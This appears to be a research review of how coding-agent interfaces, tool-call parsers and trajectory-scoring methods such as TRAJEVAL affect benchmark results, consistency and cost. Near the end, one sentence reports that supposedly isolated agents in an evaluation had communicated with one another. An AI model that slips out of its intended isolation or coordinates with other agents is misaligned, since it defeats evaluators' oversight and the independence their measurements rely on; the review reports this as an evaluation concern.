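| Scratchpad | The shell, plus a tool to write free-form notes |

The tasks were 65 issues from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark of bug reports from real repositories. Three models (Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) made ten attempts at each issue with each of the six interfaces, which gives 11,700 trajectories.

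Each typed tool repackages something the shell can already do. Viewing lines 20 to 65 of a file, for example, is a one-line shell command. The search tool sends the question to a second instance of the same model, which runs ordinary shell searches, without an index, and returns what it finds. The researchers also inspected 100 Python actions sampled from the runs. Of these, 89 matched shell operations directly, and 8 were test scripts of a kind that shell-only agents often write and run themselves. The other 3 had broken syntax, so their purpose was unclear.

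The match is close but imperfect. The search tool makes extra model calls outside the main conversation, so the agent gets more computation as well as a different way to make queries. The typed tools also seem to check their arguments more strictly than the shell does, so the agent may catch mistakes it would otherwise miss.

For each model, the share of attempts that resolved the issue (the patch passed hidden tests) was similar across all six interfaces. The researchers expected this because they had designed the interfaces to be equally capable. The agents differed across interfaces in how reliably they succeeded, what they read and how much they cost.

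### Consistency: a 4.7-fold gain is five issues

According to the abstract, structured tools improve consistency by up to 4.7 times. This figure comes from Qwen, whose pass^9 (the chance that nine attempts at the same issue all succeed) rose from 0.020 with the shell alone to 0.094 with typed tools.

These values are easier to judge as numbers of issues. With ten attempts, an issue adds 1 to the total if all ten succeed, 1/10 if nine succeed, and nothing otherwise. Qwen's total is 0.020 × 65 = 1.3, which means it solved either one issue ten times and three issues nine times, or thirteen issues nine times. The published pass^7 rules out the second possibility. The same calculation gives the last column of this table.

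| Model | pass^9, shell only | pass^9, typed tools | Issues solved in all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 1, then 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 17, then 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 16, then 18 |

The weakest model's 4.7-fold gain amounts to five more issues out of 65. The ratio is large mainly because the starting point is close to zero. For the two stronger models, pass^5, pass^7 and pass^9 rose by 0.013 to 0.031, equivalent to one to two issues.

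Qwen's gain is probably real. In a repeat of the comparison with 30 attempts per issue, pass^9 rose about 3.2-fold, from 0.027 to 0.087. On three other sets of coding tasks, with five attempts each, pass^5 rose by 8.0 to 15.6 percentage points. Kimi's gain also held with 30 attempts, but more attempts at the same 65 issues can't show whether it would carry over to others. On the three other sets, Kimi gained 0 to 4.4 points. Sonnet did slightly better still with natural-language search, solving 19 issues in all ten attempts, so it's unclear which interface suits it best.

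Typed tools may make Qwen more consistent by preventing errors. With only a shell, it made 3.1 errors per run when interacting with its environment, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. Typed tools cut its botched edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Calls with a wrong target, such as a file that doesn't exist, rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the stricter tools report mistakes that the shell lets pass. The researchers did not test whether fewer errors caused the greater consistency, but this explanation fits the small gains of the stronger models, which made few errors to begin with.

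### Wider reading, similar patches

To measure how much an agent's reading varies, the researchers compared the sets of files that it read in different attempts at one issue. For two attempts with file sets R₁ and R₂, the distance is

$$d(R_1, R_2) = 1 - \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}$$

If one attempt reads files A, B and C and the other reads B, C and D, they share two files out of four, so the distance is 0.5. The average distance over all pairs of attempts was larger with natural-language search than with the shell alone for all three models. It rose by 19% for Qwen and 21% for Kimi. No other interface had such a consistent effect. The final patches differed from one another about as much as they did with the shell alone.

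The researchers think the agents read more widely because they phrased their early searches in more varied ways. Kimi's search strings differed more between attempts with the new tool (average distance 0.87, versus 0.63 for the shell). But sentences vary more than search patterns even when an agent is looking for the same thing, so some of that difference may only be wording.

The effect also depends on the task. On tasks that add new features, the variation in reading rose by only 2.7% for Qwen and 0.6% for Kimi. On debugging tasks whose issue contains a full error trace, it rose by 7.5% and 2.7%. An error trace names files, so there is probably less to search for.

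To measure whether agents read the right files, the researchers counted a file as relevant if agents had read it in at least three successful runs with each interface. Natural-language search increased the share of relevant files that Sonnet found from 0.578 to 0.643, but the share of its reading that was relevant fell from 0.919 to 0.816. The abstract reports an increase of more than 11% in relevant files found, which holds for Qwen and Sonnet, but Kimi's increase was just under 10%.

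The relevance measure is weaker than its validation scores suggest. The researchers compared it with human judgments of 619 file accesses and found 94.4% precision and 97.6% recall. But people judged 575 of those accesses helpful, so labeling every access relevant would give 92.9% precision and 100% recall. Of the 44 accesses that people judged unhelpful, the measure labeled only 11 as irrelevant. The evidence that agents read more varied files is therefore stronger than the evidence that they read more useful ones.

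### Cost depends on the number of steps

Agents that wrote Python took fewer steps than agents with a shell, because each block of code did more work. The abstract gives reductions of 41.6% in steps and 56.3% in token use. The paper's averages give smaller reductions in steps: 40% for Qwen (from 77 to 46), 28% for Kimi (65 to 47) and 31% for Sonnet (80 to 55). These percentages are approximate, because the paper elsewhere gives lower shell-only averages of 64, 56 and 74 steps.

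Fewer steps save money even if the agent writes and reads just as much, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If the opening prompt has q tokens and each step adds s more, a run of T steps sends

$$qT + s\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. Leaving out the opening prompt, 60 steps of 500 tokens send 885,000 tokens, while 30 steps of 1,000 tokens send 435,000. Both conversations end up 30,000 tokens long, but the shorter run costs about half as much.

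Sonnet also seems to have worked differently in Python. With a shell, it often rewrote the same file several times before running anything. These repeated rewrites were much less common with Python, where it could edit and run code in one block.

Cheaper runs were not more reliable. Qwen's pass^9 fell to 0.002 with Python, so there was no issue that it solved in all ten attempts. Typed tools cut Qwen's input tokens by 32% but raised Kimi's and Sonnet's by 20%. Token use rose because these stronger models had been combining several operations in one shell command, and with typed tools they spread them over more steps.

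### Tools for taking notes

The hypothesis tracker and the scratchpad had little effect. The agents' scratchpad notes were often close in wording to the reasoning they produced without it. The researchers had hoped the tracker would encourage agents to weigh several explanations of a bug, but in most runs the agents recorded one hypothesis or none.

A note-taking tool that barely changes an agent's behaviour won't improve the agent much, but it may still help people observe it, because it can add structure to the log with little effect on the behaviour being measured. Ada's notes may affect behaviour more, since they reappear in later prompts.

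### Taking the typed tools away

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found much larger effects on success. They built one harness and ran it with either a full set of tools (a shell plus seven typed tools for files, search and web pages) or a shell alone. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and Mistral Medium 3.5 on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, with one run per issue in each condition.

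The middle column of this table is based on a language model's labels for each turn. The last column is the resolve rate, excluding unresolved runs that made no edit.

| Model | Issues resolved, full tools / shell only | Runs that ended without an edit, full tools / shell only | Resolved among runs with an edit, full tools / shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% / 10.2% | 27.8% / 75.4% | 35% / 40% |
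| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% / 42.4% | 24.4% / 24.4% | 58% / 56% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% / 69.4% | 2.4% / 1.6% | 67% / 71% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% / 45.4% | 1.2% / 32.8% | 69% / 67% |

The two large drops, for the smallest Nemotron and for Mistral, came almost entirely from runs that stopped before changing any code. When Mistral did edit code, it succeeded about as often with a shell as with the full tools. The runs with edits may have had easier issues, so this comparison doesn't prove that Mistral repairs code equally well with either interface. But a researcher who saw only Mistral's 23-point drop might conclude that the model is bad at fixing bugs without typed tools, even though most of the drop came from runs in which it never attempted a fix.

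A breakdown of the unresolved runs supports this. A language-model judge assigned each one to the earliest stage that went wrong. Mistral failed to find the right file in 16.0% of its unresolved runs with the full tools and 41.4% with a shell alone. In both conditions, the largest Nemotron's unresolved runs mostly found the right file and lines but produced a patch that didn't work. Human annotators checked only 50 of these labels, but each agreed with at least 87.5% of the ones they checked.

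Fan and colleagues traced the smallest Nemotron's low shell-only score to its repeated calls to typed tools that the shell-only harness did not offer, apparently a habit from training. In a second benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. A low score here shows that the model didn't adapt to the interface, but is very little evidence of whether it could have done the tasks.

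The two conditions differ in more than their tools. The typed editing tools can't change a file that the agent hasn't read, and the harness automatically checks Python files after each typed edit. The shell has neither feature, and the two conditions also use different prompts. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, they compared two complete interfaces and didn't isolate the effect of the number of tools. These differences and the choice of models may partly explain why success changed so much here but not in *The Devil Is in the Interface*.

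In both studies, the weakest model benefited from typed tools, while stronger models often cost more to run with them. The largest Nemotron cost $2.33 per issue with the full set and $1.11 with a shell, and its resolution rate was 3.6 percentage points higher with the shell. That difference was significant by the paper's test, but Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of similar size between runs with identical configurations.

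Mistral's results don't fit a simple division between weak and strong models. With the full tools, it had the highest score of the four on SWE-bench Verified, but it lost a third of that score without them. On Terminal-Bench, where the tasks center on the command line, Mistral solved 39 tasks with a shell and 33 with the full set. The largest Nemotron also did better there with a shell, by 45 tasks to 40, though neither difference was statistically significant. The shell didn't always save money. Mistral's cost per task on Terminal-Bench rose from $2.22 with the full set to $2.75 with the shell.

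### One action in two notations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to offer tools to a model, each with a name and structured arguments. A command-line interface lets the model request the same kind of operation by writing a line of text with flags. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compares versions of the two that differ only in what the model reads and writes. To walk to a desk in a simulated house, an agent using the command line writes `bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'`. An agent using MCP writes a structured record with the tool's name and the same destination. A decoder turns either form into the same internal action, which the same code then checks and executes.

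Of the three studies, this one matches capabilities most closely, but it is further from software engineering. Its tasks are simulations of household chores, online shopping and school-level science experiments. The command line also differs from a free shell because the agent can issue only registered commands, one at a time. Both interfaces are bounded, and the study compares their notation.

Six models attempted 334 tasks with each of two interfaces, MCP and the command line. Neither interface was better overall. MCP scored higher in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and the command line in the other 10. The typical gap was about 4 points, which is small for sets of 100 or 134 tasks. One gap was much larger. On the household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with the command line and 20.1% with MCP. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored 56.7% on these tasks with the command line, but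 67.2% with MCP, so the two models tied with one interface and were 47 points apart with the other.

Small details of notation can affect whether an agent completes a task. In one shopping task, an agent using the command line searched for men's dress shirts, but the apostrophe in "men's" broke the quotation marks around the search text, so the decoder rejected the command. The agent tried again without the apostrophe, but later ran out of steps. With MCP, the same search worked the first time and the agent completed the purchase. Across the shopping tasks, the share of actions that failed was 1.1 to 8.9 percentage points lower with MCP than with the command line for all six models.

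Shi and colleagues also compared the two runs of each task step by step. In 94.3% of the 2,004 pairs, the runs diverged at some point, usually early and usually because the agent chose a different action. This is weaker evidence that notation changes decisions than it appears, because they don't report how often two runs with the same notation diverge. Some probably would, even at the temperature of zero that they used. If, say, 80% of same-notation pairs also diverged, the notation would account for far less than the full 94.3%.

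A second experiment avoids this problem by sampling repeatedly from the same situation. Shi and colleagues took 338 points from the tasks and varied three things separately: how the prompt described the tools, how the model had to write its action, and how the harness reported results. They sampled eight responses at each point for each of the eight combinations, or 21,632 in total. The required action format often mattered most. For Qwen3-32B on household tasks, changing only that format from MCP to the command line raised the share of unusable responses from 1% to 87%.

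That figure doesn't represent ordinary use. In complete runs with the command line, only 5.7% of the same model's attempted actions failed for any reason. Six of the eight combinations mix parts of the two interfaces, which may confuse a model in ways that a consistent interface would not. The experiment shows that notation alone can cause failures, but not how often it does so in practice.

It is also unclear after some failures what the model had decided to do. Shi and colleagues tested a repair procedure in which the model, after a rejected call, first names an action in a neutral format and then writes it in the required notation. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in all six settings, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. But because the model chooses an action afresh during the repair, some of the gain may come from reconsidering the action rather than from better notation.

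### What one interface can tell an evaluator

Success with one interface shows that the model can do the task with those tools. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill or have trouble with the interface. The log can often help distinguish these causes. Rejected calls, requests for tools that don't exist and runs that end before any edit all suggest trouble with the interface. If the model reads the right lines but writes a wrong patch, that suggests a problem with the repair itself.

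Which model performs better can depend on the interface. Mistral's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified was 2.8 points higher than the largest Nemotron's with the full tools, but 24 points lower with only a shell. Even when both models use the same interface, it may favor one of them, because that model may have had far more practice with that kind of tool in training. A claim that one model is better at software work is therefore safer if it holds with at least two interfaces.

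A description of how an agent works depends on the interface even when the agent's success rate does not. With natural-language search, Kimi resolved about as many issues as it did with the shell, but its reading varied more between attempts. Zhuo and Liu found that one model skims and another reads closely. That difference may be real, but Ada's set of tools could have enlarged or hidden it.

None of the three studies compares an agent that can run code with one that can only read it. The coding studies let the agent execute arbitrary code in every condition, and the MCP study gives both sides the same short list of actions. We therefore can't use them to predict how Ada's profiles would change if it had a shell. The studies also didn't include any model that was still at the frontier when they came out. In the two coding studies, typed tools helped the stronger models less, apart from Mistral,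 so the effect on success may be smaller still for the best current models. Differences in cost may well persist, since they depend on how much work the agent puts into each step.

An evaluator can measure the influence of an interface by running a sample of tasks several times with each of two interfaces. If A and B are the interfaces and D is the average distance between pairs of runs, such as the file distance above, the quantity of interest is

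$$D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2}$$

The first term is the average distance between runs with different interfaces, and the second subtracts the average distance between repeated runs with the same interface. If the average is 0.60 between interfaces and 0.55 within each one, changing the interface adds only 0.05, and most of the variation would have appeared anyway.

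## When the interface drops actions before they are recorded

Any distance between trajectories depends on the log, and a log can omit calls that the model wrote without showing any error. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) measured this loss on two benchmarks, on a set of programming problems, and in a training experiment. They ran open models with up to 32 billion parameters on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models.

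### One call, from text to score

Suppose a coding model has one tool, run_tests, which takes a program and returns test results. A chat template first combines the conversation and the description of the tool into one long prompt. The model then asks for the tool by writing something like this:

`{"name": "run_tests", "arguments": {"code": "def add(a, b): ..."}}`

A parser searches the model's text for a tool call. If it finds one, it passes the tool's name and arguments to the harness as a structured record. The harness executes the call and returns the observation. At the end of the run, a scorer grades the final answer or the final state of the environment.

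vLLM's *Tool Calling* explains that the template and the parser are separate settings, and whoever runs the server chooses both. One common parser, Hermes, accepts the JSON above only between two tags that mark a tool call. Qwen2.5-Coder tends to put the JSON in a fenced code block instead. The parser then finds no tags and treats the text as an ordinary reply, so the server reports success and returns an empty list of calls. In many harnesses this ends the run, and the log looks exactly like one from a model that chose to answer without testing its code.

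Let Y be the text that the model wrote. C(Y) is 1 if an independent check finds a call in that text, and P(Y) is the structured call that the parser returns. Wang and Sang call an action masked when

$$C(Y) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y) = \varnothing$$

A run that hits a turn limit is usually marked as cut off, but the structured log does not record a masked call.

A server can also restrict what the model writes, for instance by allowing only the names of available tools. Wang and Sang call this constructive suppression. It changes Y itself, so a better parser would find no hidden call to recover.

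### Two settings that have to match

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 100 simple Python tasks and 100 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, using the Hermes parser. vLLM's documentation recommends this parser for Qwen2.5 models, as does NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing* for NVIDIA's serving software. Both recommendations cover the Qwen2.5 family as a whole, and neither specifically guarantees that the parser works with the Coder models.

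The model scored 0.00 on both sets. Wang and Sang then switched to a template and parser for Qwen2.5-Coder, adapted from a community project. With these, the same weights scored 0.96 on the simple tasks and 0.19 on the multi-turn tasks. They also tried all four combinations of the two templates and two parsers, and counted how many of the 200 first responses yielded a tool call.

| | Hermes parser | Dedicated parser |
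|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated template | 0 | 196 |

The dedicated template includes example calls inside a different pair of tags from the ones the Hermes parser looks for, and the dedicated parser accepts only the new pair. With the standard template, the model writes neither pair. With the dedicated template and the Hermes parser, it presumably writes the new tags while the parser searches for the old ones. An engineer who tried the dedicated template and the dedicated parser separately would see no improvement from either, and might well conclude that the model can't call tools.

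The table doesn't show whether the model was already writing good calls, because a new template changes the prompt and therefore the model's output. To find out, Wang and Sang took the 100 stored responses to the simple tasks from the run that scored zero and extracted any JSON call with a general rule that didn't use the correct answers. This recovered 97 calls, of which 92 passed BFCL's official checker, so the model had written at least 92 correct calls in that run. This method can't recover a multi-turn score, because executing the first call would have changed everything that followed.

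The Hermes parser had no bug. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 first responses through its extraction rules and found none that it should have accepted but had missed. The failure came from a mismatch between parts that each worked as designed.

Other failures do involve faulty software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2, a much larger open model, made 1,286 valid calls in 4,000 requests on its developer's service but only 218 on vLLM. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often wrote no call. A second fault put stray text into the conversation history. A third made the parser discard calls whose identifiers lacked an expected prefix. Only the third fault is masking, because the first two changed what the model wrote. After fixes to the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026)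 describes open-source parsers that silently dropped text after certain markers and could produce invalid calls when several tokens arrived at once.

### The undercount grows with the model

In their other experiments, Wang and Sang gave models 100 programming problems and the run_tests tool. With the Hermes parser, the server recorded no calls from any of five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, but a pattern search of the raw text found many.

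| Model size | Calls recorded | Unrecorded call-shaped responses per 100 | Same, on 300 random problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 7B | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| 14B | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| 32B | 0 | 80 | 81 |

A researcher with only the server's log would report that none of these models uses tools, whatever its size. Comparing models doesn't cancel the error, because the models that attempt the most tool calls also lose the most.

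The counts are approximate. In a hand-labelled sample, 36 of the 40 responses that matched the pattern contained a real call, and at that rate the largest model's count would be nearer 72 than 80. The count may also have missed some calls, because the stored text stopped at 4,000 characters, which affected 18 of the largest model's 100 responses. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 80 and zero.

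Two controls suggest that the mismatch, not size alone, is responsible. Qwen3 models write the format that Hermes accepts, and they had at most two unrecorded calls per 100 across four sizes up to 8B. However, this comparison also changes the model family, and it includes no model close to 32B. The second control is closer because the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models used the same template and parser as the Coder models. They had 1, 11, 63, 77 and 88 recorded calls as size increased. The advice for the family therefore worked for its larger general-purpose models but for none of the coding models.

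### A constraint that changes the text

The parser accepted Llama-3.1-8B's calls, but in 23 of 100 problems the model called the function it was supposed to write, such as check_password_strength, instead of run_tests. A fuller tool description and the official template each reduced these errors only to 22. Instructing the model to reason before calling a tool increased them to 59.

Wang and Sang then added a strict schema to the official template, which limited the model's calls to those that fit the tool's definition. Wrong-tool calls fell from 22 to 0, the number of problems with an executed call rose from 73 to 97, and the number solved rose from 44 to 61. Eighteen problems went from failed to solved and one from solved to failed, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the model had solved 49 problems without the official template, and the gain from that higher baseline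 to 61 is not significant after correction for the study's 27 tests.

The number of problems solved on the first attempt also rose, from 33 to 46. No test results had come back at that point, so the constraint must have improved the model's programs. With the strict schema, the server prevents wrong-tool calls, so the log can't show whether the model still confuses the two functions. Someone who wants to study that confusion should leave the constraint off.

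Constraints can also cause new failures. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, restricted nine small models to writing valid calls. Every model succeeded on all eight single-step trials. But when the harness required a call on every turn, the weaker models had no way to stop, and one reached 869 turns before the researchers ended the run.

### Why more calls need not mean more solved tasks

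Wang and Sang also tried both setups on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark.

| | Standard template, Hermes parser | Dedicated template and parser |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | 1,389 | 1,971 |
| Call-shaped responses that the parser missed | 789 | 6 |
| Calls executed | 0 | 636 |
| Tasks with at least one executed call | 0 | 103 |
| Tasks solved | 7 | 10 |

The model solved seven tasks without using a tool. The scorer checks the final state of the environment, so the right outcome in these tasks was presumably to change nothing. The dedicated setup gained three tasks and lost none. If the setup made no difference, three changed outcomes would all go the same way a quarter of the time (p = 0.25), so this comparison had little chance of detecting an effect.

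Even when its calls are executed, the model still has to choose the right ones and use the results. With the dedicated setup, 98 of 100 BFCL multi-turn tasks had at least one executed call, but only 19 succeeded.

The same gap between calls and success appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Wang and Sang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 150 steps each, with the same data, settings and random seed, and changed only the parser. They had to make the change inside the training software, which does its own parsing and ignores the server's parser.

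| | Mismatched parser | Matching parser |
|---|---|---|
| Responses during training | 19,203 | 33,367 |
| Call-shaped responses | 8,689 | 17,608 |
| Calls executed | 10 | 16,844 |
| Held-out problems solved, before and after training (of 542) | 430, then 430 | 430, then 427 |

The matching parser also led to more responses, because an executed call keeps the conversation going. But the model trained with it did no better on new problems than the model trained with the other parser. Wang and Sang ran a second evaluation in which the model decided for itself whether to call the tool. Both trained models solved 248 problems, compared with 239 before training. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trained models runs from −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. This interval accounts only for the choice of problems. Each parser was used in only one training run, so we don't know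 how much the results would change with a different seed.

One likely reason for the missing gain is that training graded the last program the model submitted by running tests on it, whether or not the model had used its own tool. The copy with the mismatched parser therefore still learned which programs worked. Tool feedback also had little effect on success before training. In the first evaluation, which ran every program automatically and returned the test results for up to four turns, the model solved 418 problems at the first attempt and only 12 more after feedback, while 112 stayed unsolved. Wang and Sang add that training was short, adjusted only a small set of added weights and presented feedback in a different format from this evaluation. Their data can't separate these explanations.

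Training with thousands of executed calls also made almost no difference to how often the model used the tool when it was optional. It called the tool on 46 of the 542 problems before training and on 47 afterwards. A wrong parser can therefore ruin a description of how an agent works even when it doesn't detectably change the score.

### What a one-call cap discards

The matching parser accepted 16,912 calls in training, 68 more than the harness executed, because the harness was capped at one call per response. Forty responses contained several calls, 108 in total. The harness executed the first call in each and dropped the others without saving them for later.

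This loss is only 0.4% of accepted calls. It would be larger for a model that often requests several files at once, and a log of executed calls would show the model reading one file at a time. The same behaviour can also cause an error, as it did in another of Wang and Sang's runs, where vLLM rejected a request because Llama had written several calls together. A harness with a one-call rule, such as Ada's, should log the extra calls even if it never executes them.

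### How to read a zero

The most useful safeguard is to keep the model's raw output. Wang and Sang could recover the 92 correct BFCL answers only because they had stored the text. They hadn't kept the full text of some earlier training runs, so they can't say what the models in those runs tried to do. Raw output could also show whether the GLM models that Zhuo and Liu excluded from Ada's main experiment wrote bad calls or whether the parser was unsuitable for them.

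A log should also count events at every stage: requests, errors, call-shaped responses, accepted calls, executed calls, returned observations and outcomes. It should record the versions of the model, template and parser, because a publisher can change a template without changing the model. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark of very small models, shows the value of such counts. Of 658 failures, 588 occurred while the evaluator was trying to recover the JSON, before it could judge the choice of tool or the arguments. The benchmark records only the first error in each response, so some of those responses may have contained other mistakes.

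Server errors need their own category. Tang and Zheng found that Ollama, a program for running models locally, rejected every request that offered tools to Phi-3 or Gemma-3. Their harness retried, then stored a generic error message as if the model had written it. An analyst who counted calls per turn would have scored both models at 0%, although neither had run. The same weights responded to the same request on llama.cpp, another local server.

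The rate of valid calls also depends on whether it is calculated across all turns or averaged over runs. In one of Tang and Zheng's conditions, a small Qwen model produced valid calls in 85% of all turns but averaged only 34% per run, because one long loop of repeated calls dominated the total.

Before anyone interprets a count of zero tool calls, the setup should pass a positive control, a test in which a working system must produce a call. Wang and Sang provide a short script that sends a simple request with a tool and checks the name and arguments of the returned call. The script then repeats the request with the server set to require a call. If the required call also fails, the zero is not evidence about the model's willingness to use tools. If only the ordinary request fails, the model may have declined to call the tool or the parser may have missed the call, and the raw text can usually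 show which happened. Passing the required-call test is not enough by itself, because a server may process required and optional calls differently.

Developers of open models have an interest in such checks because other companies' servers affect how good their models appear. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* announced public tests of whether a provider runs Kimi models correctly.

Telling a model more firmly to use its tool does not always fix a count of zero recorded calls. When Wang and Sang tried this with the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, recorded calls stayed at zero and the number of problems solved fell from 31 to 15.

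An automatic evaluator can misgrade even a complete record. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL and a successor to τ-bench, and disagreed with the automatic evaluator on 92 of them (18.5%).

Nobody knows how often masking affects published results. Wang and Sang tested one version of one serving program, and their size and training experiments used a single kind of coding task. None of their models was near the frontier. A company that serves its own model controls both the template and the parser, so a mismatch is less likely, but outsiders usually can't inspect either. Tang and Zheng point out that a hosted service could produce the same false zeros, though they did not test any.

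Good logs of single runs also don't guarantee that the runs are independent, which pass^k and most error bars assume. If n runs have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

where σ² is the variance of a single run. With ρ = 0.5, ten runs give about as much information as two independent ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had communicated with one another, so their runs were not independent.

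## Comparing runs made with different tools: TRAJEVAL and related methods

Ada makes runs comparable by restricting the tools in advance. The alternative is to let each agent keep its own tools and translate the logs into common categories afterwards. This does not change the agent's behaviour, and researchers can apply it to runs others have already published.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, classified the actions in 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified from 43 harnesses. The logs had no common format, so they wrote 45 parsers to split them into turns. They then matched each action against 184 patterns to assign it to one of six categories: exploration, modification, testing, navigation, utility or unknown. A `grep` command in a shell and a call to a special code-search tool both count as exploration.

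The classifier agreed well with human labels on 500 turns (Cohen's κ above 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), though these turns came from only five harnesses. The median share of actions labelled unknown was 0.4% per configuration (one harness paired with one model). But the other actions can still be mislabelled. For example, the command `sed` can either print lines or change them. Ma and colleagues list it under modification, while TRAJEVAL, a more detailed method from March 2026, treats it as reading unless it has the flag that changes the file.

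### Scoring a run against a known fix

TRAJEVAL compares each run with the reference patch, the known correct fix supplied with the task. Its developers analysed 16,758 runs by three agents: SWE-agent, OpenHands (another open-source coding agent) and LiveSWEAgent, which has only a shell. The runs used seven models, five of them with LiveSWEAgent. The tasks were the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and 382 issues from PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages.

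Fixed rules extract three sets from each log.

| Stage | What the rules collect | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Files the agent opened, through `view` (SWE-agent), `fsRead` (OpenHands) or shell commands such as `cat` | Files that the patch changes |
| Read | Functions in the code that came back | Functions that the patch changes |
| Edit | Functions the agent changed, through `str_replace`, `fsWrite` or shell commands such as `sed -i` | Functions that the patch changes |

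If A is the agent's set and G is the set from the patch, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap A|}{|G|}$$

Suppose Requests has a bug in how it handles redirects, and the known fix changes four functions in two files. An agent opens eight files, including those two. It reads ten functions, including three of the four that the fix changes. It then edits two functions, only one of which is among those four, and its patch fails the tests.

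| Stage | Needed | Agent's set | Overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Read | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Edit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

TRAJEVAL assigns a failed run to the first stage where recall is below 0.5, so this one failed by editing the wrong place. If recall is at least 0.5 at all three stages, the agent reached and edited the right functions but wrote the wrong code. On SWE-bench Verified, 60–69% of the stronger models' failures with SWE-agent and OpenHands were of this kind. Moving the threshold to 0.3 or 0.7 changed the share for SWE-agent, but these failures remained the largest category for all five stronger models.

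The results differ for the shell-only agent. This table gives the share of each model's failures on SWE-bench Verified that TRAJEVAL assigned to the read stage.

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | LiveSWEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 3.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 4.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 10.7% | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 10.8% | 12.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.2% | 9.8% | 19.8% |

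All five models seem to read the needed functions less often when they have only a shell, but the same numbers could appear if the extraction rules missed more of the reading done through a shell. A shell command can print twenty lines from the middle of a function without printing the function's name. TRAJEVAL reports that its extraction gives up some accuracy to handle partial snippets. Checking a sample of shell logs by hand would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does, comparing models that use the same agent is safer than comparing agents.

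The three stages also don't measure edit quality, since two agents that change the same function in different ways get the same scores. To examine quality, the developers looked at the order of edits in 914 failed SWE-agent runs where the agent had changed the right functions. In five of them, the agent had written the reference fix exactly, apart from spacing, and then broke it with a later edit. All five intermediate patches passed the official tests.

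### Predicting pass rates

In the March 2026 version of the paper, these measures also predicted models' pass rates with a mean absolute error of 0.87 to 2.1%. That error is small compared with the differences between models, whose pass rates with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 13.2% to 66.0%. However, predicting a model's overall pass rate accurately does not mean that the measures can predict which individual runs will pass, and the predictions were tested on only seven models. The method also needs a reference patch for every task. Benchmarks with reference patches usually have tests too, so nobody would use the prediction in place of the tests.

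Among 350 issues that at least two models solved, the successful models all edited exactly the same functions in 93.7% of cases. A passing run will therefore nearly always have high edit recall, which may account for some of the accuracy. I read the result as a fairly weak check that the measures track success.

### What a reference fix leaves out

TRAJEVAL reports that agents inspect 8 to 12 times as many files and 17 to 25 times as many functions as necessary, where "necessary" means "changed by the patch". These multiples are the reciprocal of precision, so a precision of 0.05 means that an agent read 20 functions for each one in the patch. A developer fixing the redirect code would want to read the functions that call it, but TRAJEVAL counts those as excess unless the patch changes them too.

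The developers also tried a wider reference, which adds the direct callers and callees of each patched function and the files that contain them. It holds about 12 files for each file in the patch, so opening eight or ten files to fix one is not obviously wasteful. But the agents didn't read this related code very thoroughly, and average search recall fell from 0.756 to 0.292. The ranking of models by recall stayed the same under the wider reference, but 4,379 runs moved from later categories of failure into the search category, so the diagnosis of why a run failed depends on the choice of reference.

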